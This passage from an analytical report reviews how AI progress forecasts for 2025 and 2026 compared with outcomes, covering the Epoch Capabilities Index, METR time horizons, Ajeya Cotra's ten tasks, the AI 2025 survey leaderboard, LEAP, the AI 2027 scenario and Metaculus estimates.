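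Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) puts that model at 167. At 15.5 points a year, the record would gain about five more points between early September and the end of December and finish near 172, about three points above Cotra's forecast of 169. But the record rises in jumps when companies release new models, and if none comes out before the deadline, her forecast will have been slightly too high.

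Traders in Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026* became more optimistic during the spring. The midpoint of their forecast rose from about 172 on 25 March, judging by the prices Manifold showed then, to about 174 on 19 April. To reach 174, the record would have to rise seven points in under four months, faster than the trend. This is one of the few 2026 forecasts that may well prove too high.

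Epoch AI can add benchmarks to the index or rescale its scores, which may change a model's value. Under the question's rules, the resolver normally uses Epoch AI's latest official figures, but may adjust them or declare the question ambiguous if the meaning of the scale has changed. A revision to the index could account for a gap of two or three points between a forecast and the outcome.

### METR's time horizon: mostly beyond measurement

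Forecasts of the time horizon are easiest to compare as doubling times. If the horizon grows from *h*₀ to *h*₁ in a year, it doubles every 12 / log₂(*h*₁/*h*₀) months. When Cotra forecast 24 hours, Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at 4 hours 49 minutes, so she expected the horizon to grow about fivefold, doubling roughly every five months.

METR's own staff had expected faster growth. At the time of the poll, the record 50% horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, set by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. On average, twelve respondents gave a 68% chance that the horizon would exceed 16 hours by the end of 2026, and ten gave a 29% chance that it would exceed 32 hours. These answers imply a median of about 22 hours, an eightfold rise in a little over a year. One reader wondered whether that was far above trend.

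The respondents also gave roughly a 40% chance that the question would end up ambiguous, because METR had too few tasks longer than eight hours and its attempts to add more might fail. Their concern has proved justified so far. Claude Mythos Preview is already at or beyond the 16-hour limit of what METR can measure, so the lower threshold has probably been passed, but nobody can establish with confidence whether a later model's horizon is 24, 32 or 100 hours.

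Cotra abandoned her January forecast within two months. Its 20th percentile was 15 hours and its 80th was about 40 hours, a length she already doubted METR could measure. In March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she wrote that she no longer found it very plausible that AI systems would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks at the end of the year. She guessed that the true horizon would exceed 100 hours, though measurements are unlikely to confirm or refute this. Reaching 100 hours from her January baseline would require a doubling every 2.7 months.

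In September 2025, when the longest time horizon was GPT-5's, at 2 hours 17 minutes, 13 traders in Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR* (2025) forecast the longest horizon of any model released by the end of August 2026. The midpoint of their forecast was between 11 and 12 hours, and they gave a 30% chance to 16 hours or more. The forecast was clearly too low, but METR's limit makes it impossible to say by how much.

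One odd measurement has less effect on the answer to the survey's question about doubling time. A trader explains under Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026* that the calculation fits a straight line to the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date, using every model that set a record in the twelve months up to the latest record. If METR had stopped publishing after Claude Opus 4.6 in February, the fit would have used seven models and given a doubling time of 3.7 months.

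METR's limit can still make the calculated doubling time too long. If a model's true horizon is 40 hours but the calculation uses 16, the fitted line is too flat. On 8 March, the 63 traders' median forecast was a doubling time of about 3.9 months, which corresponds to a horizon of around 40 hours at the end of the year. If they were right about the models, the published figures might still make their forecast look too optimistic.

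### Cotra's ten tasks

Cotra also made forecasts for ten practical tasks, which she chose partly because they were easy to specify. In each of five areas, she picked an easier task that she thought AI systems had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026, and a harder one with about a 20% chance. She reviewed the forecasts in August on Planned Obsolescence (2026), with two AI models gathering much of the evidence.

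| Area | Easier task | By 13 August | Harder task | By 13 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | not yet | Make a festival-standard film of over ten minutes | not done |
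| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | probably done | Make an excellent text game or visual novel | not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem | done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | disputed |

Whether AI beat the disputed forecast depends on whether the forecast covered only the mathematics or also writing the paper. AI systems had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions, with proofs or counterexamples that software could verify, but several people told Cotra that the systems could not yet explain such work well enough to write the paper. She had been thinking mainly of the mathematics, so she considered the forecast beaten in spirit.

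Cotra judged that AI systems were reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics well ahead and logistics and video roughly on schedule. The number of successes does not show such a large difference. Her probabilities imply about five by the end of the year, or three by mid-August if they arrive at an even pace, and she counted three with a fourth in dispute. Her estimate must therefore reflect how early or how decisively some successes arrived, such as when several systems got full marks at the Olympiad in July. It may also be affected by the surprisingly-early bias that Lehmann describes, because more than four months of the year remained.

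## Which forecasters did better

The AI 2025 survey's respondents followed AI closely and expected it to advance quickly. A more typical crowd would probably have predicted lower scores, which would have been too low on four of the five benchmarks and perhaps closer on the fifth, SWE-bench Verified. Within the survey, though, respondents who expected very fast progress were about as accurate as everyone else.

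### The people who answered

AI Digest promoted the survey to its own followers and through its staff's networks. Binksmith and colleagues add that Ajeya Cotra, Ryan Greenblatt and Peter Wildeford, all well known in the field, published their own forecasts, so some of their followers may have taken part. Those followers had probably seen one of these forecasts before answering, which would make their answers less independent.

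According to Epoch AI, 73% of respondents said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and 80% of those had five years or less. So about 58% of all respondents were fairly new to the field, 15% had more than five years' experience, and 27% had none.

AI Digest also asked respondents when there would be a 50% chance of "High Level Machine Intelligence", meaning machines that do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half named 2030 or earlier, and 90% named 2040 or earlier. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Epoch AI says this mix of views is fairly common in the AI safety community.

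Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, so a sample with many of them will have a higher median. The effect may be modest. If these people forecast 45% on average on some test and everyone else forecast 35%, a sample split evenly between the two groups would average 40%, and one in which they made up a fifth would average 37%. A broader panel would have to differ in other ways too for its forecasts to be much lower.

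One such difference is how closely people follow AI. Readers of an AI newsletter hear of new results within days, which should make their forecasts more accurate as well as higher.

Respondents underestimated some developments. They predicted only about half of the AI companies' actual revenue, and gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to high, which it did. They expected too much public concern about technology, perhaps because people who think about AI every day can easily overestimate how much others do. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, and the question resolved at 0.625%.

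### Why a comparison with LEAP is difficult

The experts on LEAP expect powerful AI much later. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked them when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, and the median expert expected it by 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100.

LEAP's AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on 90% of the tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, and it may cost up to five times as much as a person. More than half of the panelists must also agree that it exists. AI Digest's machines had to do every cognitive task and cost less than people. LEAP's standard is therefore easier on cost and range of tasks but harder on quality. These differences don't easily explain a gap of 20 years, especially as the LEAP experts answered more than a year later and had seen the progress of 2025. The two groups very probably disagree about how fast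 AI will improve.

It is harder to tell how much this disagreement affected their benchmark forecasts, because the two groups were never asked to forecast the same score for the same date. LEAP's large miss on LiveCodeBench Pro was on a tiny set of problems, and the best system had solved one of them. The AI 2025 respondents might have done no better on it.

FrontierMath allows the closest comparison between LEAP and the survey. Todd, one of LEAP's self-described optimists, gave a lower forecast for the end of 2026 than the survey's median for the end of 2025. This suggests the survey may have attracted people with unusually high expectations, but Todd is one person, and he answered some months after the excitement over o3.

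### Early and late timelines

Forecasters within the survey can be compared more fairly because they all had the same questions and deadlines. Epoch AI compared their forecasting accuracy scores on the five benchmark questions, with higher scores meaning more accurate forecasts.

| Expected date of human-level machines | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 or earlier | −0.014 | +0.023 |
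| After 2030 | +0.059 | +0.088 |

The later group did slightly better, but if the two groups were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large 39% of the time (p = 0.39). This p-value implies a standard error of about 0.085 for the difference in means, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.09 to +0.24. If each group had roughly 200 people, the gap is less than a tenth of the standard deviation of individual scores.

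Groups with different forecasts could still get similar scores. On FrontierMath the overall median almost matched the result, so a group somewhat above it and a group somewhat below it would miss by similar amounts. Forecasting higher helped on Cybench and OSWorld, where the median was too low, and hurt on SWE-bench Verified. If every score had risen faster than expected, the people with early dates would probably have done better. The comparison also uses only five outcomes.

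The benchmark results of 2025 also give little reason to prefer an earlier date for the arrival of human-level machines over a later one, because respondents with later dates predicted the results just as accurately. This weakens an inference from the respondents' overall accuracy. AI Futures Project noted that their median date was 2030 and that they were about right on benchmarks, which would "naively" suggest that such machines are on track for 2030.

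People can agree on how fast scores will rise and still disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. A crucial difference between them is how closely they think benchmark scores track progress towards human-level AI. RE-Bench, for instance, gives a system a clearly defined problem and quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once.

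### The leaderboard

AI Futures Project's announcement of the results gives people's ranks but not the scoring formula. The published scores ran from about −6 to 2, and typical scores were close to zero. In both timeline groups, a minority with very poor scores pulled the mean below the median.

A logarithmic scoring rule would produce this pattern. It takes the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened and subtracts the logarithm of the probability a reference forecast gave it. If the reference is 50%, someone who gave the actual outcome 99% gains 0.68 and someone who gave it 1% loses 3.9, so one confident mistake can outweigh several good forecasts. The survey may have used a different rule with a similar effect.

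The organisers ranked all 413 people on the leaderboard together, and also ranked the 138 who forecast before the o3 announcement separately from the 275 who forecast after it. The separate rankings are fairer because the later group had seen a result that greatly changed the outlook for FrontierMath. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, came 41st overall and 8th in the earlier group. The top 41 therefore included eight early forecasters (6% of their group) and 33 late ones (12%), so late forecasters were about twice as likely to finish in the top 41.

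How questions were resolved also affected the rankings. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected the question about chemical and biological risks to resolve as ambiguous, because OpenAI had replaced the rating system it referred to. Epoch AI's final results list it as a yes, which favoured forecasters who had given it a high probability.

### Cotra and the AI Futures Project staff

Ajeya Cotra came third, although she forecast too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, where she forecast too low. She recorded her answers on 13 December 2024, a week before the o3 announcement. Jonas Vollmer of AI Futures Project was 10th overall and 8th among those who answered after the announcement, which means only two earlier forecasters finished above him. Cotra was one of them, so she must have been first or second among the 138 people who answered before o3.

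The median Cybench forecast was 20 points below the actual score of 82%, so any forecast that was too high, even one of 100%, was closer in percentage points. Cotra said her worst answer was on revenue, but it was slightly closer than the median forecast, so it is unlikely to have cost her many places in the ranking. She thought she had done fine on OpenAI's risk ratings and had somewhat overestimated public concern.

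Cotra remarked that her errors reversed the conventional wisdom that people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate how useful AI is in practice.

AI Futures Project reports the results of three staff members:

| Forecaster | Overall rank | Rank within group | Worst question relative to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas Vollmer | 10th | 8th of 275, after o3 | SWE-bench Verified |
| Thomas Larsen | 16th | 14th of 275, after o3 | RE-Bench |
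| Daniel Kokotajlo | 41st | 8th of 138, before o3 | RE-Bench |

All three high-ranked forecasters overestimated progress on their worst question. They did particularly well on Cybench, where scores rose faster than the median forecast, and on public concern, which rose more slowly than the median forecast. Expecting rapid progress helped them on one benchmark and hurt them on another, so their high ranks do not show that higher forecasts were generally better.

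All three named staff of AI Futures Project finished in the top tenth. If their results were independent, there would be about a one in a thousand chance of this happening by luck, but colleagues who share a view of AI tend to do well or badly together. The organization also named only staff who agreed to be named, so others may have done worse.

Some other evidence points to skill. Wildeford, who regularly ranks among the top forecasters in other contests, came 14th. But this leaderboard covers only one year and a few related questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* cites research in which superforecasters stayed accurate over several years of geopolitical questions, which is much better evidence of lasting ability. The leaderboard's top forecasters would need to do well again on the 2026 questions to show that kind of ability.

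### AI 2027's overall grade

Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland also helped write AI 2027. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of overall progress from about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted to closer to 75%.

A scenario differs from a median forecast because its authors may choose a story faster than the one they consider most likely. In AI 2027, AI systems take over all coding early in 2027 and advance to superintelligence within the year. By the time of the grading, Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s, after both had moved later during 2025. The finding that progress was slower than in the scenario therefore only partly reflects its authors' judgement as forecasters.

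At 65% of the predicted pace, the final stage of the scenario would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. A revised estimate that also allows for slower growth in computing power and research staff puts it between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The grade also depends on which version of a prediction counts. METR's 80% time horizon rose 1.04 times as fast as a typical fast trajectory from the forecasters' model. But the graph they published mistakenly showed a steeper curve, and the horizon rose only 0.66 times as fast as that curve. Their forecast of AI's effect on research productivity also did poorly, mainly because they later lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start of 2025.

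The scenario predicted revenue more accurately than the survey did. It predicted that OpenAI's revenue would reach $18 billion a year by the end of 2025, and it reached about $20 billion. It also predicted that OpenAI's valuation would reach $500 billion in June, but that happened in October. The scenario was graded by the people who wrote it, but they published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet, so others can check the grades.

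### The small Metaculus copies

The copies of the survey on Metaculus show how much a forecast can depend on when people make it. An early list of estimates there came from three to five people per question. It probably dates from December 2024, because its estimate of 14% for FrontierMath is lower than the score OpenAI reported for o3 that month. A later list was made after two of the questions about OpenAI's risk ratings had resolved.

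| Benchmark | Early list | Later list | Latest estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.01 | 1.22 | 0.933 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.3% | 90.2% | 81.8% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 62.3% | 73.9% | 82.6% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 52.3% | 72% | 71.9% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 14% | 59.8% | 42.4% | 40.7% |

The early estimates were too low on all five benchmarks. On the four scored in percentages, they missed by about 18 points on average, while the survey's medians missed by 10. In the later list, three estimates were too high and two were too low, and the average miss was about nine points.

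The early FrontierMath estimate was close to the 11% that the survey's respondents gave before o3. This suggests that the Metaculus copy did worse at first because its forecasters answered early, not because they had a different outlook. But there were so few forecasters that a single newcomer could also change an estimate considerably. By about 20 December, Metaculus had eight forecasters on Cybench and the estimate had risen to 70.3%.

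News of o3 did not improve every forecast. On SWE-bench Verified, the early list was less than four points too low, and another early Metaculus estimate, from five people, was almost exactly right at 79.8%. The later estimate of 90.2% was more than nine points too high. The latest estimates are less informative because the questions stayed open until the end of 2025.

About ten members of a Harvard AI safety student group made some of the highest forecasts when they answered the same questions in February 2025, in Metaculus' *Harvard's AI Safety Student Team* (2025). Six of them also forecast when human-level machines would arrive, and their median was July 2031, slightly later than the survey's. Yet the group's forecasts of 72.5% on FrontierMath, 94.2% on SWE-bench Verified and 1.45 on RE-Bench were all far too high. Only its forecast for Cybench, 81.2%, was nearly exact.

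The students had similar interests to the survey's respondents and expected human-level AI at a similar time, but their benchmark forecasts were much higher. All the students answered after the o3 announcement, which explains part of the difference. It doesn't explain the whole difference on FrontierMath, because the survey's respondents who answered after o3 had a median forecast of about 51%. The ten students came from one group and could easily have influenced each other. People who agree that human-level AI is near can also expect different scores on a particular benchmark.
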